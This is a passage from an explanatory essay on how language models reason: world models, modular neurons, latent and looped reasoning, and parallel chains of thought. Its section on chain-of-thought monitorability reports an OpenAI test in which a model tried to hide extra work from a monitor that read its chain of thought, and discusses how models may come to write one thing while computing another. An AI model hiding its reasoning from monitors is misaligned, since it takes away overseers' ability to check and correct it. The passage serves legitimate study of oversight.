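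Spiegel also suspects that language models learn many rules of thumb. Researchers found that the Othello network uses rules such as "if B4 hasn't been played before A4, B4 is empty", which don't hold in every game. Similarly, a model could learn from a huge amount of text which words go together, and so accept "the apple is in the fridge" and reject "the fridge is in the apple" without knowing anything about size.

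He is right that the Othello result can't be generalized to floors and dishes. But it does refute the stronger claim that next-token prediction can only teach a network which tokens tend to follow which. The distinction between rules of thumb and a model of the board is also less sharp than it seems. If a set of rules produces a representation of the board that experimenters can read and edit, and the network's moves change to match the edits, the rules together work as a model of the board, even if it is sometimes wrong.

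### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined how wrong an implicit world model can be. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and trained transformers on taxi rides, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". The models produced a valid next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route.

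Vafa and colleagues show why a score like that can mislead. Suppose people play a version of Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high and seven columns wide, where any move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, but more than 99 per cent of its moves will be legal. They therefore used two stricter tests:

- If two routes end at the same corner, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
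- If two routes end at different corners, the model should accept the continuations that are possible from one corner and reject them from the other.

The models did far worse on these tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by a model's directions, the map had streets at impossible angles and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours. Many people took this as evidence that next-token prediction produces good answers without a coherent picture of the world.

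In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found the map inside the most accurate of these models, which had trained on random walks through the city. Their probes identified 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. For nearly every intersection they could test, they could also make the model complete the ride from a new place by editing its record of the taxi's position.

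To test whether the model had learned the streets, researchers inserted an intersection into its hidden state, fed the model a turn direction, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93 per cent. The model also had an internal signal that tracked the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

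The model failed because it lost track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of the hidden state, so their signals overlap. On rides like those in training, which started nine moves from their goal, the signal for the current intersection is strong enough. Vafa and colleagues tested pairs of intersections that were typically 32 moves apart, and their detour test forced the taxi onto an unlikely turn three-quarters of the time. After many moves, with the goal still far away, the correct signal weakens. Another intersection's signal can then exceed it, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. This led to illegal turns on 8.5 per cent of the long rides and 25.6 per cent of the rides with detours. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors.

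The taxi study is therefore no longer good evidence that next-token prediction fails to learn a map, though it is still good evidence that a network with an accurate map can fail to navigate correctly. An accurate map is therefore not enough to make the system reliable for its users. Spiegel's objection also still applies, because a street grid, like an Othello board, is a finite set of positions with a fixed set of legal moves.

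### Grammar and reasoning in different neurons

The Othello and taxi networks each learned one small world. A large language model has to handle grammar, arithmetic, the motion of objects and people's feelings, and it might use the same mechanisms for all of them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains. They chose the domains to match the human brain's separate networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people.

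They looked for the neurons that each task depends on. A neuron here is a unit in one part of each layer that outputs a single number, and the models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them. Testing each one separately would take far too long, so Han and colleagues used a shortcut called attribution patching. It starts from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one respect and need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are" and "The key on the table" needs "is". The method then has four steps:

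1. Run both inputs through the model and record every neuron's output at the last token before the answer.
2. For each neuron, subtract its output for "key" from its output for "keys".
3. Calculate the gradient, which is how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if that neuron's output rose slightly.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient.

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it has the same output for both inputs or has no effect on the verb. The score estimates how much the model's verb prediction would change if the experimenter replaced the neuron's output with its value from the other input. This estimate may be inexact because it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the neuron's output.

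For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the task's pairs, usually about a thousand, and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 460 neurons in the first case and about 120 in the second. A clustering program that used only the overlaps largely recovered the four domains.

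Even tasks in different domains use some of the same neurons. They share about 60 times more than two lists of neurons drawn at random, which would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent.

Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by disabling them (ablation). They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' outputs with the values they would have had for the other input in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

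| Domain | Tasks | What changes in an example pair | Overlap within the domain / with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain / in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "keys" becomes "key" | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 / 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 86 + 15 becomes 86 + 16 | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 / 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A torch shines on charcoal or on a steel blade | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 / 4.1 |
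| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali wins or loses a competition | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 / 2.0 |

The differences in the table are statistically significant except the accuracy lost in social reasoning. Language neurons were the most specialised, because disabling them badly damaged grammar and had almost no effect on anything else.

In an example from Han and colleagues, one of the models explains how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. When the researchers switched off its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but still got the physics right. When they switched off its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions. This resembles the double dissociation in brain-damaged patients, except that the researchers chose which neurons to switch off.

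The tasks within a domain share vocabulary, so the overlap might only reflect similar wording. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It got 77 per cent of the language pairs right but only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs, where chance is 25 per cent, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. If wording alone produced the four groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity also matched the four domains much less closely than grouping them by neurons did.

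The comparison is weaker evidence that the separation comes with the ability to reason, because GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models and differs from them in many ways besides reasoning.

The developers trained the models to predict text and follow instructions, and didn't design these divisions. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other. Predicting the last page of a detective novel, for example, may require deduction, a sense of people's motives and some idea of how bullets travel, all at once. Han and colleagues conclude that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because brains and language models developed it independently. But the models learned from text that people wrote, so the two cases aren't fully independent.

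### How much of a language model's work is language

If grammar and reasoning use different neurons, processing language may be a minor part of what even a language model does. Other parts of the model would do most of the computation between reading words and producing them. Consistent with this, the early layers contain language neurons but hardly any reasoning neurons, which are concentrated in the middle and later layers.

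Han and colleagues didn't measure how much of the model's work is processing language, though, and their method would miss a lot of it. "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" have the same grammar, so neurons that help the model read both problems produce nearly the same output for each and score close to zero, however essential they are. The comparison of hard and easy syllogisms in the brain scans had the same weakness. Han and colleagues also analyzed only the last token before the answer, when the model has already processed most of the sentence, and left out the parts of the network that move information between tokens.

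The main ablation test has a related problem, because replacing a language neuron's output with its value for an almost identical sentence may change hardly anything. Han and colleagues checked one of the models by setting the neurons to zero instead, and accuracy fell by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on the others. Language tasks were still affected more, but their drop was less than half as large as with the original method.

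The separation between domains is clearest among the few neurons with the highest scores. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5 per cent instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the gap narrowed, with overlap of 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Comparing larger lists mathematically accounts for some of this narrowing, but it also suggests that many of the less important neurons are shared. The match with the brain is also looser than it looks. Han and colleagues left many of the tasks untested on people, and they assigned syllogisms to the brain's multiple demand network, which Kean and colleagues found did not respond more to harder syllogisms.

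Han and colleagues posed every task in text, which is the main limit on what their results show about AGI. A model that reads "a heavy bowling ball on a tall thin plastic stand" doesn't have to find the ball, judge its weight or notice that the stand is thin, because the sentence gives it that information. The neurons they call physical may therefore serve only to reason from descriptions. Researchers could test this by giving a model that also processes images the same scene as a photograph and as a sentence, then checking whether disabling those neurons reduces its performance equally on both.

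## Whether machine reasoning has to be written in words

Han and colleagues looked at what happens inside a network just before it answers. The strongest models of 2026 usually write at length before answering, because writing makes them better at hard problems. An AGI would probably have to think in words too if writing helps because it is language, but if it helps by giving the network more steps of computation, something other than words could supply those steps.

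### Why writing helps

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers (61 in DeepSeek's larger model), and the last layer's output can't go back to the first during the same pass. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), Hashim says this limit is why even frontier models write out their reasoning.

Suppose a calculation has 200 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and there is no shortcut. If each layer could do one step, a single pass through DeepSeek's 61-layer model would complete 61 steps. If the model then wrote the result as a token, the next pass could start from there, and four passes would finish the calculation. By writing 1,000 tokens, the model can run about 61,000 layers in sequence instead of 61.

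Only the written token passes from a language model's last layer back to its first. Later passes can also look up hidden states from earlier positions in the text, but each layer can read only what the layers below it produced, so this doesn't allow a longer sequence of calculations. For the same reason, adding meaningless filler tokens to the input lets a model do more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence.

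According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), prompting models to think out loud makes them more capable and also moves more of the relevant computation into natural language. The depth limit explains the gain in capability, but any medium that carried results from the end of one pass to the start of the next would also get around it. Words are easier for a model to use because training text is full of worked solutions. A model can already continue from "2 × 16 = 32, so", whereas it would have to learn a new medium from scratch.

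### Whether errors pile up

LeCun has long argued that a system which generates one token after another can't stay reliable for long. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and no error can be undone, the probability that *n* steps all succeed is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

For *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000 this is 0.37. For 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if errors can't be undone. If the model repairs 99 per cent of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.00001 per step. The model then completes 1,000 steps with probability 0.99 and 10,000 steps with probability 0.90. Repairing even half the errors would raise the probability of completing 1,000 steps from 0.37 to 0.61. Written reasoning makes repair fairly easy because the earlier steps stay in the input, where the model can reread them. Outside programs can find errors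 too, as the Lean compiler does for DeepSeek's proofs.

Even small models do far better than the argument predicts. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on five sets of maths problems. It wrote about 5,300 tokens per problem and got 61 per cent right on a single attempt. If one bad token always ruined the answer, the model could have produced only about one bad token in every 11,000 to get that score. It is much more likely that it made many more mistakes than that and recovered from most of them.

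Larger models work for much longer. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes reasoning language models that operate computers, carry out research projects and are starting to advance science. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test that mixes logic puzzles with generalisation. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. Both models generate their output one token at a time.

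The argument that errors compound does not establish a general limit on reasoning in text. It still applies to errors that nobody catches, so it is more relevant to something like a negotiating plan, which no compiler can check, than to a proof.

The argument also applies to reasoning in hidden states, because they too form a chain of steps. That chain may be more fragile than one made of words. When a network picks a token, it in effect rounds its hidden state to one of about 100,000 entries, which discards small disturbances, much as a digital circuit rounds a noisy voltage to 0 or 1. A hidden state fed straight back into the network isn't rounded. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026), Yerram, He and Choi cite research in which adding latent steps made the hidden states degenerate until they were all similar.

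### How much a hidden state can hold

The usual case for reasoning without words is about capacity. A token from a list of 100,000 carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits,

while a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits,

which is nearly 8,000 times as much. Choosing a word therefore discards information. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), Kshirsagar gives the example of a hidden state that represents real uncertainty between several next steps, which disappears once the model commits to one word. Some researchers hope that a model could keep several continuations open in one vector.

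An Othello position shows how the extra room could help. Each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty, so any position fits into 64 × log₂ 3 ≈ 101 bits. A model would need at least seven tokens to write one position down, and many more in any normal notation, but a single hidden state has room for more than a thousand positions.

Capacity is only an upper limit, though. Changing the last bit of every number in a hidden state will rarely change what the network does next, so many of the 131,072 bits make no practical difference. Information packed into the same vector can also interfere, as it did when the taxi network navigated incorrectly because the signals for thousands of intersections overlapped.

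Capacity also isn't the same as useful information because a network can recompute its hidden states from the text alone. The states therefore contain no new information about the problem, only the results of computation the network has already done. Passing those results on is valuable because of the depth limit, but if a result is short, such as the number 48, a token is just as useful as a format with room for 131,072 bits.

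Finally, the next pass has to be able to use what it receives. Ordinary training teaches a network to take in the vectors that stand for tokens, not its own final hidden states. For these reasons, latent reasoning should help most when intermediate results are large, such as a board position or a scene, and least when they are short, such as the subtotals in a sum.

### Feeding the hidden state back in

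Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is the method that most later research on latent reasoning builds on. Hao and colleagues introduced it. Instead of turning the last hidden state into a token, Coconut uses the hidden state itself as the next input. In the notation of Yerram and colleagues, if *Q* is the question and *H* is the function that gives the network's last hidden state, latent step *k* is

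*z*ₖ = *H*(*Q*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ₋₁).

After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

A language model can't do this without further training, so Coconut replaces written reasoning in stages. For the problem of counting pizza slices, training would go roughly like this:

1. The model learns from a full written solution: "2 × 16 = 32", "2 × 8 = 16", "32 + 16 = 48", and the answer.
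2. A latent step replaces "2 × 16 = 32". Training adjusts the network to make the correct answer as probable as possible, given the question, the latent step and the two remaining written steps.
3. Latent steps replace the other written steps one by one, until only hidden states come between the question and the answer.

The developers never specify what the hidden states should contain, as long as they make the correct answer more probable. But even a model that ends up reasoning without words learns to do so from written solutions, which guide the whole training process.

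Coconut does worse than written reasoning on grade-school maths. Yerram and colleagues compared methods on a model with about a billion parameters. The model solved 61.9 per cent of the problems when it wrote out its steps, using 27 tokens on average, and 45.3 per cent when it used Coconut with six latent steps. A related method called CODI, which trains the latent model to match some of the internal numbers of a version that writes its steps, reached 53.0 per cent. On an easier set of problems, CODI tied with written reasoning at 99 per cent.

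In that comparison, the written solutions were bare equations. Yerram and colleagues then used harder problems, with solutions of about 350 tokens that a language model had written in its normal style. The best latent method reached about 40 per cent of the accuracy of written reasoning. Latent reasoning did worst on the problems with longer solutions, where a model has the most to gain from extra steps. These solutions were still short by current standards, as the small model in Koriagin and colleagues' tests wrote 15 times as much.

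These results come from small models with little training. Methods like Coconut also fix the number of latent steps in advance, while a model that reasons in writing can take as many steps as it needs. The results are good evidence that current methods don't scale to long problems, but they do little to show that no method could.

Koriagin and colleagues tried a compromise in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model blends vectors from a learned list of 12,288 at each reasoning step and uses the mixture as its next input, instead of choosing a single token. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and compared it with the same model trained by a similar method to reason in text. On a single attempt, the blended version was right 57.3 per cent of the time, against 61.3 per cent for text. With 32 attempts at each problem, it found the correct answer at least once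 for 86.2 per cent of problems, against 82.4 per cent for text. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

Blended steps therefore seem to make a model's attempts more varied but less dependable. The variety is worth having when a proof checker can pick out the right attempt, but not when the user gets only one answer. The blended version also took slightly more steps than the text version, about 6,100 against 5,300.

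### Whether models use their latent steps

Coconut's best results are on puzzles about what follows from a chain of statements such as "every A is a B" and "every B is a C". To test whether the latent steps are responsible, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, 2026) trained versions of GPT-2 and then removed the latent steps at test time. They also trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut, but with fixed placeholder tokens in place of Coconut's hidden states, so the end of one pass never fed into the start of the next.

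| Kind of reasoning | Chain puzzles | Chain puzzles, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 79.0% | Not tested | 41.9% | Not tested |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the chain puzzles, where the results look best for latent reasoning, Coconut beat written reasoning by 19 points. But it did just as well without its latent steps, and the placeholder model scored nearly as high, so most of the advantage must come from the staged training rather than from latent reasoning. That training apparently taught the network to solve these puzzles without any intermediate steps.

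On arithmetic, by contrast, removing the latent steps cut Coconut's score by nearly four-fifths and CODI's by more than a third. CODI also matched written reasoning on this test, which is decent evidence that hidden states can sometimes replace words in reasoning.

Removing the steps doesn't show whether their content matters, since the gap itself could disrupt the model. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran a model on two problems with different answers and copied hidden states from one run into the other. In arithmetic, copying all the latent steps together strongly shifted Coconut and CODI towards the answer to the problem the steps came from, so those steps do carry part of the solution. On the chain puzzles, copying them had almost no effect.

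A variant of Coconut trained with some of the stages mixed scored 30.8 per cent in arithmetic with its latent steps and 39.1 per cent without them. The mixed training may have preserved its tendency to write out its steps, in which case removing the latent steps would have let it return to written reasoning, which it did better.

Earlier researchers converted latent steps into words and found intermediate results, which they took as evidence of a hidden scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in control models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them. As with the probes in the Othello network, finding information in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it.

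A test in chess produced an even more negative result. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter model to explain and choose moves, replaced the written explanations with latent steps one section at a time, and then applied reinforcement learning, during which the share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 per cent. A version that reasoned in words reached 52 per cent.

Kshirsagar then replaced the latent steps with random noise of the same size, or with one fixed vector for every position, and the model played as well as before. Removing the steps made it play slightly worse. Only setting them to zero had a severe effect, reducing legal moves to 9 per cent. What the model had learned was in its parameters, and the latent steps contributed almost nothing specific to the position on the board. But the model was very weak at chess, still making illegal moves 39 per cent of the time, so it may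 not have had any useful calculations to store.

Written reasoning needs the same scrutiny, because earlier studies found that a model's written steps don't always reflect how it reached its answer. The presence of either kind of step therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is reasoning with it.

### Symbols that are not words

A model can also reason in tokens that have no meaning in any human language. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo of IBM added a set of reserved tokens to a model's vocabulary, with names such as A, F and BB. These tokens start out as random vectors. To teach the model to use them, the researchers went through four steps:

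1. They gave the model a question, a written solution, a string of reserved tokens (chosen at random in the first round) and the answer. While producing the answer, the model could look back at the question and the reserved tokens but not at the written solution. Anything it needed from the solution had to pass through the positions of the reserved tokens.
2. They took the written solution away and trained the model to produce a string of reserved tokens from the question alone, followed by the correct answer.
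3. They repeated these two steps several times, with the model now choosing the reserved tokens.
4. They had the model try several strings for each question, used another language model to score the resulting answers, and reinforced the strings that led to good ones.

The finished model might respond to a problem about a car journey with a string like "C AE F A BB D" and then give the distance. On tests of mathematics, following instructions and combining facts from several texts, it did about as well as the version that reasoned in words, while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

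This is better evidence than Coconut's that reasoning doesn't have to be in words, because the model stopped using words without a clear loss of accuracy. It also counts against the capacity argument. If the reserved list had 64 symbols, each symbol could carry at most 6 bits, much less than an ordinary token, let alone a hidden state. So few bits per symbol can apparently be enough if the model learns during training what to encode in them. But part of the gain may come simply from the extra computation at each added position, as Aswal and colleagues' results with placeholder tokens suggest.

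Ramji and colleagues describe the result as a learned "abstract reasoning language", partly because a few of the symbols are very common and most are rare, as with words. This pattern is weak evidence that the symbols have meaning, since random typing also produces it. Only the model uses this code, so it isn't a language in the sense that English is. The model reasoned in the code instead of in words, but it learned the code with the help of written solutions, and its reward came from a language model that judged written answers.

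### Looped transformers and the Astra dispute

A looped transformer makes each pass deeper by sending the hidden states through some of its layers several times before it emits a token. Suppose a network has 40 layers and runs the middle 20 three times. Each pass then goes through 10 + 60 + 10 = 80 layers, but the network only has to store the parameters of 40. Running a layer again takes as much arithmetic as running a new one, so the direct saving is in the size of the model. There may be a further saving if doing more in each pass lets the model write less.

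Coconut avoids words by replacing the written tokens between passes, while looping does so by adding computation within a pass, and a looped model can still write afterwards. Looping goes back to a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer, and recent examples include ByteDance's Ouro. Kshirsagar notes that Ouro's developers got no significant gains from reinforcement learning, which has been the main way to improve models that reason in text. They partly blamed software that handled variable depth poorly, so the problem may be more with the engineering than with looping itself.

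Looping became controversial on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in Astra, under the name "recurrent depth". Many AI safety researchers were alarmed, because they read models' chains of thought to find out what the models are doing. They worry about "neuralese", reasoning in a form people can't read.

Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the model that OpenAI released in 2023. Hashim takes this as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose each pass goes through 100 layers in GPT-4 and 200 in Astra. A problem that needs 100,000 layers in sequence would take 1,000 tokens with GPT-4 and 500 with Astra. Doubling the depth at best halves the writing, so it can't replace a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens. The conclusion would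 be very different if looping had repeated the layers 50 times.

Many of the critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that several experts feared OpenAI's example would make the technique normal, and that other companies would extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki's figure for Astra doesn't resolve the concern about later models, because nothing in the design stops a developer from adding more loops.

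There was also evidence that Astra could do a surprising amount of reasoning without writing. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, looping is unlikely to fully explain this ability.

Raschka attributes Astra's shorter chains of thought to its greater capability, not to looping, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article. He argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. His argument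 explains shorter chains of thought well, but it is less convincing for problems that Astra solves with no chain of thought, because the model then has to fit the whole solution into the passes that produce the answer.

### What makes written steps less necessary

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examined how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one. They found that models reason better without written steps if they have a lower perplexity after their initial training on text, and that some changes to the architecture have the same effect.

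Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the *i*th token of a text the probability *p*ᵢ, its perplexity over *n* tokens is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the basic aim of training a language model, so the ability to reason without writing out the steps seems to come with ordinary progress. This is plausibly because texts often give a result before the working, or omit the working, so a model has to do the calculation internally to predict the result.

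In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence of the same relationship and argues that every leading developer should publish its own figures. Better prediction may not be the cause, since models with low perplexity also tend to be larger and better at nearly everything. Either way, stronger models need written steps for fewer of the problems people give them.

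In September, Kahn reports, Pachocki said he expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. The study reaches the same conclusion, but it also found that some architectural changes add to the effect.

According to Astra's system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on maths problems without a written chain of thought and estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes. This means that Astra can solve about half of the problems that take people 30 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Even so, half an hour of a person's mathematical work is far more than most people could do in their heads.

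The written chain of thought also became a less reliable guide to the reasoning. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules about what to write in their chains of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can change its wording on request has at least some freedom to write one thing while computing another. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

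That freedom had limits when the problems were hard. OpenAI had Astra solve extra maths problems while trying to hide this work from a second model that monitored its chain of thought and actions. Astra could solve the problems only by writing out its reasoning, and the second model detected it every time.

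## Running several trains of thought at once

A chain of thought is slow because each token has to wait for the one before it. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, as some maths problems were even for Astra, developers can still save time or improve the odds by running several trains of thought together. Researchers use "parallel thinking" for at least four different arrangements. Suppose a language model has to find the fault in a long computer program:

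- Independent attempts: ten copies of the model each search the whole program with no contact between them, and a person or another program compares their answers at the end.
- Branching: one model reads the program, sends a branch to examine each of ten files, then collects the findings and carries on alone.
- Linked streams: ten streams search at the same time and can read each other as they go, so when one rules out a file, the others can skip it.
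- Superposition: the model writes nothing, but one hidden state represents three suspect lines at once, and the next pass through the network updates all three.

Superposition is the odd one out, because there is only a single sequence of steps and the alternatives share each step.

### Ten attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use independent attempts is to pick the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called *self-consistency*, in 2022. A model answers the same question several times, and its solutions differ because the program draws tokens at random.

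If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and the attempts really are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

That is a large gain from a weak model, but it is only useful if something can recognise the successful attempt. A proof checker can do this, but a vote does considerably worse. Even if every wrong answer is different, the right answer has to turn up at least twice to win outright, which happens 62 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of attempts make the same mistake, that mistake will usually win, and more attempts make this more certain.

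The figure of 89 per cent also assumes that a failed attempt says nothing about the next one. Copies of a model share their parameters and training, so they share blind spots too. Suppose the model solves half the problems 40 per cent of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that ten attempts solve a problem is now

(1 − 0.6¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.50.

In the extreme case, where the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, ten attempts are no better than one.

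Real models lie somewhere in between. The text-reasoning model that Koriagin and colleagues tested was right on most single attempts. If every problem had been equally hard for it, at least one of 32 attempts would practically always have been correct. But it failed all 32 attempts on more than a sixth of the problems.

Developers can try to make the attempts less alike. *OPE* (2026) describes a method that uses outlines to steer the attempts towards different parts of the problem. The method improved results on several sets of maths problems, with the largest gains on the hardest. Other developers try to save computation. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) describes a controller that monitors all the attempts together, using signals such as how far they agree. But attempts that make the same mistake will also agree, so early agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

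### Splitting a train of thought and rejoining it

Independent attempts repeat the same work, while branching can divide it. One example is Multiverse, a 2025 method that Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, describe as follows:

1. The model writes a shared beginning.
2. Several branches continue from it at the same time. Each can read the shared beginning and its own text, but nothing from the other branches.
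3. The model merges the branches and continues as a single stream.

Branching takes less time than writing the parts one after another because much of the time in a large network's forward pass is spent moving the parameters from memory to the processor. Once they are there, computing ten tokens takes little longer than computing one.

The saving depends on how much of the task can be divided. If a fraction *s* of the work is strictly serial and *n* streams share the rest equally, the work gets faster by a factor of

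1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

For a task that is 30 per cent serial, ten streams give a speedup of 1 / (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7, and unlimited streams would give only 3.3. The streams also rarely finish together, and *Second Thought* (2026) points out that the merge has to wait for the slowest branch. If one of the ten takes twice as long as planned, the speedup drops to 2.3.

Branches can also be alternative attempts at the same task instead of parts of it. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that uses one seed solution to choose where the reasoning should fork, then samples new continuations from those points. In tests on three models and three datasets, it used up to 30 per cent fewer tokens than ordinary parallel attempts and cut the running time by up to about 57 per cent. Savings like these could come from sharing the early reasoning. If ten solutions of 3,000 tokens share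 their first 1,000, the model writes 21,000 tokens instead of 30,000. But a mistake in the shared part affects all ten.

More recent systems use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to branch. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examines 1,156 places where a reproduction of one such system, Parallel-R1 (2025), branched while solving competition maths problems. The branches tended to be paraphrases of each other. This makes sense, because the training rewarded correct answers and gave the model no reason to try different approaches. If a solution has a 20 per cent chance of being right, ten paraphrases of it still have a chance of about 20 per cent, whereas ten independent solutions would have about an 89 per cent chance of including a right one.

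The proposed remedy is to penalise branches that resemble each other at the start, where the model chooses its strategy. Copies of a model inherit its blind spots, and training the model to think in parallel can make them worse.

### Streams that read each other

Branches that can't see each other may repeat the same failed idea for thousands of tokens. *Group Think* (2025) proposed letting each stream read everything that the others have written so far. Su and colleagues train models to work in a similar way. At each step *t*, the probability of a token in any stream is

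*p*(next token in this stream | all tokens before step *t* in every stream).

In Multiverse, by contrast, the part after the bar includes only the shared beginning and the branch's own tokens.

The result is like a table in which each column is a stream and each forward pass fills in one row, writing one token in each column or leaving the cell empty. A token can't depend on the other tokens in its row, so two streams could still start on the same idea at once, but the next token in each stream could take the overlap into account.

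Text of this kind rarely occurs naturally, so Su and colleagues had strong language models write examples, and discarded any in which a stream used information it could not yet have seen. They then trained two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the most demanding set-up, one stream received a logic question, a second solved it while the question was still arriving, and a third checked the solution as the second wrote it. The comparison model read the question, solved it and then reviewed its answer, all in one stream.

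| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Longest stream | Time taken (one stream = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Solve, then review | 65.0% | 4,207 | 4,207 | 100 |
| 1.7 billion | Solve and check together | 65.7% | 3,820 | 2,454 | 58 |
| 4 billion | Solve, then review | 65.2% | 4,251 | 4,251 | 100 |
| 4 billion | Solve and check together | 65.6% | 3,777 | 2,455 | 59 |

The linked streams were about 1.7 times as fast, and accuracy hardly changed. That is a good result, because two streams that write can't do much better than twice the speed of one. But the gain was only in speed, so it doesn't show that linked streams can solve harder problems. The models were also small and had little training in the new format.

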